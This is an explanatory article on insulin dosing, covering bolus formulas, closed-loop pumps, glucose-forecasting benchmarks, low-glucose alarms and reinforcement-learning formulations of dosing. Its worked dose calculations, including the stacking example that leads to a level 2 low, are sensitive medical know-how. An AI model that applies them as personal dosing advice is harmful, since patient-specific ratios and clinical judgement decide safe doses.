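# Reinforcement learning for insulin dosing and supervised glucose forecasting

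## Insulin, glucose and the devices that dose it

People with diabetes who need insulin must choose doses several times a day, and a wrong dose can endanger them within hours. Researchers apply two kinds of machine learning to this problem. Supervised forecasting fits a model, called a forecaster, to recorded data to predict a person's future glucose. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that converts device data into a dose, by scoring the glucose levels that follow each dose. A policy's doses change the glucose levels it uses to choose later doses, whereas a forecaster's predictions do not by themselves affect glucose. Both methods must fit into a treatment that has its own dose calculations and safety targets, and commercial devices already automate much of that treatment without a learned policy.

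### Diabetes and insulin treatment

Glucose is the sugar that blood carries to the body's cells as fuel, and insulin is the hormone that lets many of those cells take it up. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so the person has to take insulin for life. About 9.5 million people had type 1 diabetes in 2025, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds weakly to insulin and the pancreas gradually makes less of it, is far more common. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of roughly 462 million people. Other drugs are enough for many people with type 2 diabetes, but 30 to 40% use insulin, according to *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026).

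A healthy pancreas releases a small amount of insulin continuously and more at each meal. Insulin treatment imitates both. Basal insulin is supplied steadily through the day and night. A bolus is a single larger dose taken for a meal or to correct high glucose. Some people inject both kinds. Others wear a pump that infuses fast-acting insulin under the skin and covers the basal need with very small, frequent amounts. Many also wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor that estimates glucose from the fluid under the skin, usually every five minutes.

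Insulin is hard to dose because each unit keeps lowering glucose for several hours, so a person doses for a meal before knowing how the meal will affect their glucose. A pump can stop adding insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered. The remedy for too much is to eat sugar or, in an emergency, to have someone give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* also points out that basal needs differ between days and even between minutes with exercise, illness and food.

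Much of what causes those changes in glucose is not recorded. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) used data from 643 people in four clinical trials of automated insulin devices, and only the trial in children under six included carbohydrate records. An algorithm often has only the rise in glucose to go on, and a rise looks much the same whether a meal or a fever caused it.

### Lows and highs

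Hypoglycaemia means glucose below 70 mg/dL. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024) divides it into three levels. Level 1 is 54 to 69 mg/dL. Level 2 is below 54 mg/dL, where the brain begins to run short of glucose and the person needs to act at once. Level 3 is any episode in which the person needs someone else's help to recover, whatever the reading, and it can progress to seizure, coma or death. People who have had diabetes for a long time, or who have frequent lows, often lose the warning signs of shaking and sweating, and for some the first sign is confusion.

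Hyperglycaemia, glucose above 180 mg/dL, does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The best evidence comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which randomised people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or standard treatment. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, averaged about 7% in the intensive group and about 9% in the standard group, and the intensive group had 50 to 76% lower rates of these complications. High glucose can also become an emergency. With far too little insulin, the body burns fat instead of sugar and the blood turns acidic, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis. Still, an hour at 220 mg/dL usually does little harm, while an hour at 40 can be fatal, so any sensible dosing rule has to treat low glucose as the more serious error.

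### Working out a bolus

People on insulin, and the calculators in their pumps, mostly use one formula:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how much one unit lowers glucose. Clinicians set both for each patient. For example, *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* gives its one "typical" simulated person a ratio of 15 grams per unit and a factor of 20 mg/dL per unit. Insulin on board is an estimate of how much of the insulin already given has not yet acted.

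Suppose this person aims for 110 mg/dL. At noon the sensor reads 110 and lunch contains 90 grams of carbohydrate. Glucose is on target and no earlier insulin is still active, so the bolus is 90 ÷ 15 = 6 units. At two o'clock the sensor reads 200, which calls for a correction of (200 − 110) ÷ 20 = 4.5 units. But part of the noon dose has yet to act. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* calculates the remaining insulin as a straight-line decline, so with a four-hour duration, half of the 6 units remains after two hours. Subtracting those 3 units leaves a dose of 1.5 units. The remaining 3 units and the new 1.5 are together enough to lower glucose by 90 mg/dL, to the target.

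If the person forgets about the noon bolus and takes the full 4.5 units, 7.5 units are now active. At 20 mg/dL each, they lower glucose by 150, to 50 mg/dL, which is a level 2 low that arrives hours after the mistake. (This assumes that the body has absorbed lunch by two o'clock; carbohydrate still in the gut would make the drop smaller.) Taking a new bolus while an earlier one is still active is usually called stacking, and here it causes a low even though each dose looked reasonable on its own.

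Calculators apply the formula differently. The tubeless pump subtracts insulin on board from the correction only. The calculator in *AIDCare*, a prototype for diabetes care, subtracts it from the whole dose, sets any negative result to zero, and assumes that insulin on board decays exponentially rather than linearly. For a 30-gram snack at two o'clock, with glucose at 110 and 3 units on board, the pump's rule gives 2 units and the prototype's gives none. Which is safer depends on how much of lunch is still to be absorbed, which neither calculator measures.

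### The loop of sensor, algorithm and pump

Automated insulin delivery connects a CGM to a pump through an algorithm. Every few minutes, the sensor sends a reading, the algorithm calculates the dose, and the pump delivers it. The Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin, gives a very small dose every five minutes to steer glucose towards a target that the user sets between 110 and 150 mg/dL. Most commercial devices are "hybrid" closed loops, in which the algorithm handles background insulin and, in some devices, corrections, while the user still announces meals. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, notes that current systems still rely on people to announce exercise as well as meals.

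Two classical kinds of controller do most of this work. PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative, adds up three terms:

dose = P × (glucose − target) + I × (running sum of all past gaps from target) + D × (latest change in glucose)

P, I and D are constants that an engineer or clinician tunes. The first term responds to how high glucose is now, the second, a running sum, to a persistent gap from the target, and the third to how fast glucose is changing, so falling glucose reduces the dose even while it is still high. If the total is negative, the pump can only stop, because it can't remove insulin. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, criticize the method for overestimating doses after meals. This may happen because glucose stays high for a while after eating, so the running sum keeps growing, and none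 of the three terms accounts for insulin that has been delivered but has not yet acted. The MiniMed 670G, which in September 2016 became the first approved automated system, added a correction for this called insulin feedback, as Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*.

At each glucose reading, model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the person to predict the outcome of several dose plans, applies the first step of the best one, and repeats. The model includes the insulin already in the body, so the controller can cut delivery before glucose falls too low. Namazi and Shakeri describe Control-IQ, the algorithm in Tandem's pumps, as a controller of this kind that adjusts the basal rate, suspends it when it predicts a low, and adds automatic correction boluses. Emerson and colleagues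 object that these controllers typically rely on linear or simplified equations, which miss much of how glucose behaves. A better forecaster could therefore improve them, although a forecast that is useful to read is not always reliable enough for dosing.

### Targets, and how close current systems come

Clinicians judge glucose control over about two weeks of sensor data. Time in range is the share of time glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and time below range is the share it is under 70. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean, measures how widely glucose swings. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) pooled 37 randomised trials of seven commercial systems, in which 2,228 people with type 1 diabetes used the devices. The table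 sets the pooled results beside the goals in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*.

| Measure | Goal for most adults | Trials in adults | Trials with mean age under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range, 70–180 mg/dL | above 70% | 70.8% | 64.1% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | under 4% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | under 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | under 25% | 26.8% | 31.4% |
| Coefficient of variation | 36% or less | 34.5% | 39.4% |

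Four per cent of a day is just under an hour. The goals for older adults allow more time above range but less time below it. They should spend more than 50% of the day in range and less than 1% below 70 mg/dL.

So the average adult on a commercial system roughly meets the goals, which is a fairly high standard for a learned policy to beat. An earlier meta-analysis that Di Molfetta and colleagues cite found about 11 percentage points more time in range with such systems than with other insulin treatment, or about two and a half hours a day, and slightly less time below range.

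Many individual users still miss the goals, so averages make the devices look somewhat better than they are. In *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System*, Renard, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) followed 75 adults for a further year after a trial. In that trial, Omnipod 5 users had spent 61.2% of the time in range, against 43.8% for people on ordinary pumps. Over the extra year the group averaged 62.3% in range and 1.22% below it. Nearly everyone (97.3%) kept time below range under 4%, but only 20% met the goals for both time in range and time below range. Almost all of the group's time out of range was spent above it. A new controller would have to give such people more insulin, or better-timed insulin, while keeping time below range under 4%.

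Rankings of the devices are less reliable. In the pooled adult trials, time in range ran from 63.1% with the Omnipod 5 to 74.4% with the MiniMed 780G, but the Omnipod trial mainly enrolled people whose glucose was poorly controlled at the start. *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* (Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues, 2026) reports time in range in ordinary clinic use among 213 London adults as 73.4% for the 780G, 67.5% for the Omnipod 5 and 67.0% for Control-IQ. The median time below range was 1% on all three. The groups wore different sensors, and the researchers decline to say which device is best.

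Severe hypoglycaemia is too rare for most trials to compare its rate between groups. Jendle and colleagues randomised 252 people to daily injections or a MiniMed 670G or 770G. Among those who started with HbA1c at or below 8%, the device group spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL than the injection group, or about 70 minutes less a day. The device group had 1.82 severe hypoglycaemic events per 100 patient-years, which is about one event among 129 people over six months. A trial of this size could miss a doubling of that rate, so researchers use time below range as a substitute measure.

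The evidence is more limited for type 2 diabetes. Across nine trials with 714 adults, Di Molfetta and colleagues found that time in range was 18.4 percentage points higher with automated delivery, with no difference in time below range. They rate the certainty of the time-in-range result as low. Manufacturers are also trying to remove the need for users to announce meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reviews a feasibility trial of the next MiniMed algorithm, Vivera, in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Early results suggest that the algorithm may meet glucose targets without meal announcements.

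### The UVA/Padova simulator

Letting an untrained policy practise on patients would be unethical, so most research on learned dosing uses simulation, usually the UVA/Padova simulator. Its equations track food through the stomach and gut, insulin from the skin into the blood, and glucose between the blood and the tissues. A virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in those equations. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing algorithms. The full version has 300 virtual patients, but academic work often uses Simglucose, a free Python version with 30 (ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children). Simglucose also simulates the errors of commercial sensors and pumps, as *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes.

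The simulator lets researchers run years of treatment in an afternoon and try doses that would injure a person. However, Emerson and colleagues observe that almost all such simulators leave out exercise, stress and illness. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* confirms that the UVA/Padova model leaves out physical activity, and it tests its own controller during exercise on a different simulator, built from the data of 20 real patients. In the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova model, the same meal also produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, whereas real people's sensitivity to insulin shifts over the day. A 2017 version added that shift and the early-morning rise in glucose that many patients experience.

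These omissions matter more for a learned policy than for a PID controller with three constants, because a policy with thousands of parameters can closely fit patterns in the virtual patients that no real patient shares. Emerson and colleagues expect policies trained on virtual patients to perform worse in real use, where factors missing from the simulator also affect glucose.

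## How supervised models forecast glucose

Forecasting models mostly avoid the simulator problem because they learn from recordings of real people. For each moment in a recording, the correct answer is the glucose that the sensor reported half an hour or an hour later, so researchers can train and score a model without giving anyone a dose of insulin.

### Training a forecaster

Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026) set up a typical version of the task in *MetaboNet-Bench*, using 13 public datasets from people with type 1 diabetes. Each input window covers 15 hours in 180 five-minute steps, with a glucose reading, the insulin delivered and the carbohydrate logged for each step. The target is glucose over the next hour, and they focus mainly on the 30-minute forecast because it is relevant to automated insulin delivery. They left out people who inject their insulin because a long-acting injection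 works for longer than the window. They usually replace a missing carbohydrate entry with zero, so an unlogged meal and no meal produce the same input.

Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. The model produces a forecast for each window, a program compares it with what happened, and an optimiser nudges the parameters to shrink the loss. The usual loss is the squared error:

loss = average of (predicted glucose − actual glucose)²

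The square root of this average is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is in mg/dL, like glucose. Because the errors are squared, one error of 20 mg/dL counts as much as four errors of 10 mg/dL.

Squaring the errors also pulls forecasts towards the mean. Suppose a model receives identical data for five windows, and glucose an hour later is 110 in four of them and 60 in the fifth. Forecasting the mean, 100, gives the smallest average squared error, 400, compared with 500 for a forecast of 110 and 2,000 for a forecast of 60. So the best forecast by this measure doesn't show that the person's glucose ends up low one time in five.

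How researchers divide the data matters too. Windows that start five minutes apart are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient avoids this. Namazi and Shakeri train on 70% of the people in each trial, use 10% to choose settings and test on the remaining 20%. Glucose can be much harder to forecast for people the model has never trained on. In *GlucoBench*, a benchmark of five datasets, Sergazinov, Chun and colleagues (2024) tested models on later data from people in the training set and then on new people. On the largest type 1 dataset, error was about 14% higher for the new people with a linear model and 7% higher with a transformer. Jeffries and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 19.7 against 20.1 mg/dL for their best model at 30 minutes. Most of that gap probably reflects which people were in each group, since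 using the last reading as the forecast, which involves no training, produced a similar one.

### From "no change" to transformers

The simplest forecaster is persistence, which repeats the latest reading for every future time. Any trained model should beat it. Linear extrapolation extends the slope of the last 15 minutes. Ridge regression predicts glucose as a weighted sum of recent glucose, insulin and carbohydrate values, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

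The neural networks are more flexible. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM or a GRU, goes through the window one step at a time and updates a list of numbers, its memory, which it uses to make the forecast. A transformer instead compares the steps in the window with one another and learns how much weight to give each earlier step. Jeffries and colleagues built a transformer called GluForecast, which predicts how much glucose will change from the latest reading. The table lists the RMSE of five of their forecasters in mg/dL.

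| Forecaster | Trained parameters | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | none | 15.1 | 26.3 | 41.5 |
| Linear extrapolation | none | 14.7 | 30.6 | 60.9 |
| Ridge regression | 1,048 | 11.5 | 22.0 | 36.5 |
| LSTM | 202,000 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 33.4 |
| GluForecast (transformer) | 819,000 | 10.4 | 20.0 | 33.2 |

Extrapolation does slightly better than persistence at 15 minutes and far worse at an hour, because glucose rarely keeps rising or falling at the same rate for that long. Ridge regression, with about a thousand parameters and only two hours of history, achieves roughly two thirds of the transformer's improvement over persistence at 30 minutes. The LSTM and the transformer perform almost equally well.

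Neural networks also need enough data to outperform simpler models. Sergazinov and colleagues compared models on five much smaller datasets, with five to about 200 people each. Linear regression or ARIMA, another classical model, was the most accurate on three of the datasets, and a transformer was the most accurate on the largest. The researchers recommend simple models when data are scarce and for forecasts at night.

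Insulin and meal records reduce forecast error only slightly. GluForecast's 30-minute error was 20.7 mg/dL without either and 20.0 with both. For ridge regression, the difference was about 0.1. Insulin was more useful than meal records for most models, which fits Jeffries and colleagues' observation that people log carbohydrate a few times a day at best, while pumps report insulin every five minutes. The gains were larger just after meals, but averaging over the whole day dilutes them. A model can therefore score well while making little use of insulin data, which is a serious fault when someone uses the model to compare doses. Namazi and Shakeri tested that use separately, in simulation.

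### Accuracy in four trials

Namazi and Shakeri trained and tested forecasters separately on each of their four trials. Participants in DCLP3, DCLP5 and PEDAP used Control-IQ, and those in IOBP2 used the iLet. The table gives the 60-minute RMSE in mg/dL. DLinear is a linear model that forecasts glucose from past glucose alone, and AttenGluco uses a transformer's attention mechanism to combine glucose with insulin.

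| Trial | Ages | People tested | Persistence | DLinear | GRU | AttenGluco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 14–71 | 24 | 27.9 | 23.1 | 22.3 | 22.0 |
| DCLP5 | 6–13 | 20 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| PEDAP | 2–5 | 21 | 37.7 | 34.3 | 29.5 | 30.0 |
| IOBP2 | 6–79 | 67 | 31.2 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 24.2 |

The best model in each trial has an error about a fifth lower than persistence, as does GluForecast on the MetaboNet data. The difference between GRU and AttenGluco is well within the statistical uncertainty. Error depends more on the patients than on which of these two networks is used. Errors in young children are about 8 mg/dL larger than in DCLP3, and Jeffries and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped markedly in patients under 20. Error also depends on when the forecast is made. In DCLP3, AttenGluco's 60-minute error was 15.1 mg/dL for forecasts made between midnight and 6 a.m.,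 and 27.5 mg/dL for forecasts made soon after a bolus.

An error of 22 mg/dL is large compared with the differences in glucose that matter in treatment. If the forecast for an hour from now is 90 mg/dL, a typical error could mean that the person's glucose will actually be below 70.

RMSE figures from different papers are hard to compare. Gluformer, an earlier transformer, has a published one-hour error of 15.4 mg/dL, but it scored 36.4 at 60 minutes in MetaboNet-Bench. The two tests used data from different people and calculated error differently. For the 15.4 figure, Sergazinov and colleagues, some of whom also built Gluformer, calculated an error for each window across the whole hour and reported the median. This includes the first minutes, which are easier to forecast, and gives little weight to the worst windows, which may be the ones that lead to harm. A model's improvement over persistence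 on the same data is a better guide than its raw RMSE.

### What an average error hides

*GluPredKit* (2024), which describes a software package for testing forecasters, notes that RMSE treats a 20 mg/dL error the same whether glucose is 65 or 165 mg/dL. Low readings are also rare, so they contribute little to the average, and a forecaster can have a good RMSE while predicting them badly.

A forecaster can have a lower RMSE than another and still miss more lows. Suppose that 5% of windows end in a low of 65 mg/dL and the rest end at 70 or above. Forecaster A predicts 85 for every low and is exactly right otherwise. Its mean squared error is 0.05 × 20² = 20, so its RMSE is about 4.5. Forecaster B always predicts 12 mg/dL too low, so its RMSE is 12. If an alarm sounds whenever the forecast is below 70, A misses every low. B predicts 53 for each low and catches them all, but it also raises a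 false alarm whenever glucose ends between 70 and 82.

B is also easier to correct. Its error is constant, so lowering the alarm cutoff from 70 to 58 removes the false alarms and keeps every true one. Raising A's cutoff to 86 would catch the lows, but it would also set off an alarm for every true value from 70 to 85, because A gives the same forecast whether glucose will be 65 or 85.

Error grids are an older attempt to score errors by their consequences. A grid plots predicted glucose against actual glucose and is divided into zones of risk. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes the best-known grid, proposed by Clarke and colleagues in 1987. In zone A, the prediction is within 20% of the true value. Zone B contains larger errors that would not lead to wrong treatment, and zone C contains errors that would prompt unnecessary treatment. In zone D, glucose is dangerously low or high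 but the prediction is in the healthy range. In zone E, glucose is low and the prediction is high, or the reverse. All of forecaster B's predictions fall in zone A, while 5% of forecaster A's fall in zone D, so B ranks better on the grid even though A has the lower RMSE.

Parkes and colleagues published an updated grid in 2000, based on a survey of 100 endocrinologists, and the Diabetes Technology Society has since revised it. On the Society's grid, 87.7% of GluForecast's 30-minute forecasts fell in zone A and 0.53% in the risky zones, C to E, compared with 80.8% and 1.37% for persistence. At one forecast every five minutes, 0.53% is about one and a half risky forecasts a day. In Namazi and Shakeri's results, models often rank differently on the grid than on RMSE. For instance, the trained model with the worst 60-minute RMSE in IOBP2 had the fewest forecasts in the risky zones of the Parkes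 grid.

Error grids also have limits. Researchers designed them to judge whether a glucose meter's current reading is good enough to act on, and a percentage calculated over all forecasts still mostly reflects uneventful moments. A version for continuous monitors also checks whether the predicted change from one reading to the next is right. *Interpreting Deep Glucose Predictive Models for Diabetic People Using RETAIN* (2020) describes how this version sorts forecasts into accurate, benign and erroneous ones.

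### Training on what matters clinically

Wolff, Schaathun and colleagues (2025), in *Blood Glucose Prediction Algorithms Require Clinically Relevant Performance Criteria Beyond Accuracy*, argue that trivial models can score well on RMSE because most recorded glucose is in the target range. A model can lower its RMSE by always predicting in-range values, even if it misses rapid swings. They propose a composite score that combines RMSE, how much time the forecast gains over waiting for the reading, and how well it identifies lows and highs. They compared five methods on the public OhioT1DM dataset. The data-driven model with the lowest RMSE was poor at predicting lows and highs, and a ridge regression trained with a loss that gives extra weight to clinically critical values did better.

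Passant and Corradini (2026), in *A clinically weighted loss function for risk-sensitive blood glucose forecasting*, trained the same transformer twice to forecast up to two hours ahead, once with the ordinary loss and once with a loss that weights each error by its clinical risk and by the glucose range. During lows, the weighted loss reduced the RMSE from 39.8 to 29.8 mg/dL and the share of erroneous forecasts from 13.2% to 8.1%. However, it raised the RMSE from 31.8 to 33.8 mg/dL in the normal range and from 44.9 to 52.3 mg/dL in the high range. Since lows are the more urgent danger, this looks like a good tradeoff for a low-glucose alarm. It is less clearly good for dosing, because inaccurate forecasts of highs give poor guidance on how much insulin to add.

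Scores for lows alone can mislead because they cover only the windows in which glucose turned out to be low. A forecaster that predicts lows too readily does well on these scores, which don't penalize it for predicting lows that never happen. This may partly explain why crude linear extrapolation was the best forecaster in the lowest glucose range up to 30 minutes ahead in MetaboNet-Bench. It extends any fall in a straight line, even when the fall is about to stop. A test of low-glucose alarms therefore has to count false alarms as well.

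### Warning of lows

Namazi and Shakeri built such a test using the four trials. A low begins at the first of three consecutive readings below 70 mg/dL and ends after three consecutive readings at or above 70. Every five minutes the forecaster predicts glucose for the next hour, and an alarm sounds if any predicted value is below a cutoff. Alarms must be at least an hour apart. An alarm is true if a low begins within the following 60 minutes and false otherwise. Each alarm can count for only one low.

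The cutoff is adjustable, as with forecasters A and B. For each model and trial, the researchers chose the cutoff that came closest to two false alarms per patient-day on the validation patients without going over, then used the same cutoff for the test patients. The trained models produced between 1.94 and 2.78 false alarms a day. This allowance is fairly generous, because the test patients in DCLP3 had 641 scored lows in 1,516 days, which works out to about six false alarms for every low.

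The main result is recall, the share of lows that had an alarm at least 15 minutes before they began. Averaged over eight trained forecasters and four trials, recall was 49.5% for lows that started within half an hour after a bolus and 67.6% for all other lows. The table shows two of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Trial | Lows after a bolus / all lows | DLinear, after a bolus | DLinear, other lows | AttenGluco, after a bolus | AttenGluco, other lows |
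|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3 | 32 / 641 | 86.6% (67–100) | 91.5% (89–94) | 65.6% (42–86) | 89.3% (87–92) |
| DCLP5 | 305 / 1,967 | 31.5% (22–42) | 56.2% (52–60) | 35.4% (25–47) | 64.9% (59–70) |
| PEDAP | 424 / 2,786 | 22.5% (14–33) | 43.1% (38–49) | 27.0% (19–36) | 52.3% (48–57) |
| IOBP2 | 113 / 2,205 | 81.1% (73–89) | 85.9% (84–88) | 74.2% (64–84) | 80.5% (78–83) |

All 32 combinations of model and trial had lower recall after a bolus, and in 19 of them the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The strongest evidence comes from the children's trials, DCLP5 and PEDAP, in both of which one network, Glimmer*, had recall about 30 percentage points lower after a bolus, with intervals from roughly 20 to 39 points. In DCLP3 only 11 people had any lows after a bolus, so AttenGluco's interval there runs from 42% to 86%, and intervals that wide can't be used to rank the models. In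 IOBP2 the iLet gives frequent small boluses automatically, so "after a bolus" often means after a much smaller dose than in the other trials.

Part of the difficulty may be that bolus data reach the forecaster too late. If a low starts ten minutes after a bolus, a 15-minute warning has to come five minutes before the bolus is in the record. Glucose is also harder to forecast around boluses in general. In PEDAP, the GRU's 60-minute error was 37.5 mg/dL just after a bolus, compared with 29.5 mg/dL overall.

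Recall falls sharply as the required warning time increases. In PEDAP, the GRU gave at least five minutes' warning of 91% of lows, at least ten minutes' warning of 74%, at least 15 minutes' warning of 50% and at least 25 minutes' warning of 21%. Sugar takes time to reach the blood, and suspending the pump takes even longer to help, so a five-minute warning often only lets the person treat the low sooner. Recall was lower after a bolus in 24 of the 32 comparisons when ten minutes' warning was required, and in all 32 when the requirement was 20 or 30 minutes.

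Simple models did well in DCLP3 and IOBP2. DLinear had the highest overall recall in both (91.6% and 85.5%), even though the GRU and AttenGluco had lower RMSEs and DLinear's glucose forecast can't use insulin data. A linear model with just three inputs (the latest reading, its change over the last five minutes, and an estimate of insulin on board) came second in both trials. Even persistence, which with a tuned cutoff is just an alarm that sounds when current glucose drops below a set level, gave 15 minutes' warning of 74.6% of lows in DCLP3. Many people already set such alarms on their monitors. The networks were clearly better in the younger children in PEDAP, where the GRU's recall was 49.5% and the three-input model's was 31.3%. The GRU still gave no 15-minute warning for about half of the lows.

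Glimmer* is PatchMLP, another network in the same test, trained with a loss that depends on the glucose level, so comparing the two directly tests the effect of weighting the loss. The weighted loss raised overall recall in PEDAP from 38.9% to 48.2%. In the other three trials, recall rose by one to three percentage points, which is within the uncertainty. For lows after a bolus in PEDAP, recall went from 22.8% to 22.9%, so the extra warnings in these children came almost entirely at other times.

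## How deep reinforcement learning learns to dose insulin

A reinforcement learning program, known as an agent, chooses the insulin dose itself, whereas a forecaster leaves that choice to a person or another algorithm. The agent can't be trained by comparing each dose with a correct answer, because recordings show only which dose someone took, not which would have been best. Instead, it tries doses, nearly always in a simulator, and learns from the scores it receives. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks estimate how good each dose is or choose the dose directly. According to *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, the method needs no prior knowledge of physiology, whereas model predictive control needs a model of the person. The simulator still models physiology, however, so an agent trained in it can learn only about effects that the simulator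 includes.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices whose results depend partly on chance. The table lists the parts of this model and the form each takes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020).

| Term | Meaning | In the study |
|---|---|---|
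| State | Everything about the patient that affects what happens next | 13 numbers inside the UVA/Padova simulator |
| Observation | The information the agent receives | A sensor reading and the insulin delivered |
| Action | The agent's choice | An insulin dose, every five minutes |
| Transition | How the state changes after an action | The simulator's equations and a partly random meal schedule |
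| Reward | A score for each step | The negative of a risk score that rises faster for low glucose than for high |
| Discount | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards | 0.99 per step |

Every five minutes the agent receives an observation and gives a dose. The simulator then calculates the next state, and the agent receives a reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount:

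return = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Most work gives the agent control of insulin only and leaves eating to the patient. In *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), the agent can recommend eating carbohydrate as well as taking a bolus, with an amount and a time for each.

### Why one glucose reading is not enough

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, without knowing the past. A glucose reading alone doesn't satisfy this assumption. The person from the first section, whose sensor reads 200 mg/dL at two o'clock, needs a correction of 1.5 units if 3 units of the lunch bolus are still active, but 4.5 units if no insulin is active. An agent that receives only the reading can't tell these cases apart.

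When part of the state is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) lists two causes of hidden state in the simulator besides slow-acting insulin and unannounced meals: the liver releases glucose during fasting, and sensor noise hides the true glucose level.

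Fox and colleagues replace the hidden state with the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. The doses indicate how much insulin is still active. The readings show how glucose has responded, and a rise that the doses don't explain suggests a meal. A GRU, a recurrent network also used for forecasting, processes the whole window. The researchers chose four hours because it worked well in tests, and a longer history didn't improve results in their simulation. They warn that such a short window discourages the network from learning longer patterns, which could matter more for real patients.

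Basu and colleagues tested what happens without any history. They used one virtual adult, removed the sensor noise, and allowed doses of 0 to 5 whole units. A run ended if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200 mg/dL. An agent that received only current glucose did little better than a simple hand-written rule. It settled on giving 1 unit at every step, even when earlier insulin was still active. They then added a single number to the observation:

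active insulin now = λ × active insulin one step ago + last dose

λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly insulin wears off, so this number is like insulin on board in a bolus calculator. With it, the agent learned when to give no insulin, and none of its ten test runs ended in low blood glucose. An agent with a recurrent network and a 15-step dose history earned about the same reward, but it often overdosed after meals and took almost three times as long to train.

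They conclude that current glucose and active insulin are enough to handle insulin's lingering effect, without four hours of raw data. This is convincing for insulin, at least in the simulator. It is a weaker argument against longer histories in general, because they tested one patient with a perfect sensor. With a noisy sensor, it takes several readings to tell a real rise from an error.

### Learning the value of a dose

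One way to find a good policy is to learn Q-values. A Q-value is the total future reward expected after giving a certain dose in a certain state and following the policy from then on. If the Q-values are right, choosing a dose is easy: pick the one with the highest value. Q-learning starts with arbitrary values and corrects them after each step:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

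The learning rate α controls the size of the correction, and "best next Q" is the highest Q-value among the doses available in the next state.

Suppose that the agent's estimate for giving 1 unit in some state is −50. It gives the unit and receives a reward of −3. In the state that follows, the best available dose has a Q-value of −40. With a discount of 0.99, the dose now looks worth −3 + 0.99 × (−40) = −42.6, which is 7.4 better than the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent adds a tenth of that difference:

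new Q = −50 + 0.1 × 7.4 = −49.26

The correction is small because one step is weak evidence. Next time, the same dose might come just before an unannounced meal and lead to a different result. If the outcome were always the same, 22 such updates would close about nine tenths of the gap.

This rule needs no record of which dose caused which low. When glucose drops too far, the agent gets a bad reward, which lowers the Q-value of the action just before the drop. Later updates pass that reduction back one step at a time, towards the dose that caused the low. At five-minute steps, a low four hours after a bolus is 48 steps away, so this can take many updates. Multi-step methods shorten the process by adding up several observed rewards before using an estimated Q-value. With 12-step returns, each update reaches back an hour. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep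 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines this method with prioritised replay, in which the agent trains more often on the steps where its estimates had the largest errors.

### The discount and late lows

The discount factor γ determines how much low blood glucose long after a dose counts when the agent values that dose. A reward n steps after the dose has weight γⁿ. The table shows the effect of γ with five-minute steps.

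| Time until the event | Steps | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 94% | 53% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 89% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 24 | 79% | 8% |
| 4 hours | 48 | 62% | 0.6% |

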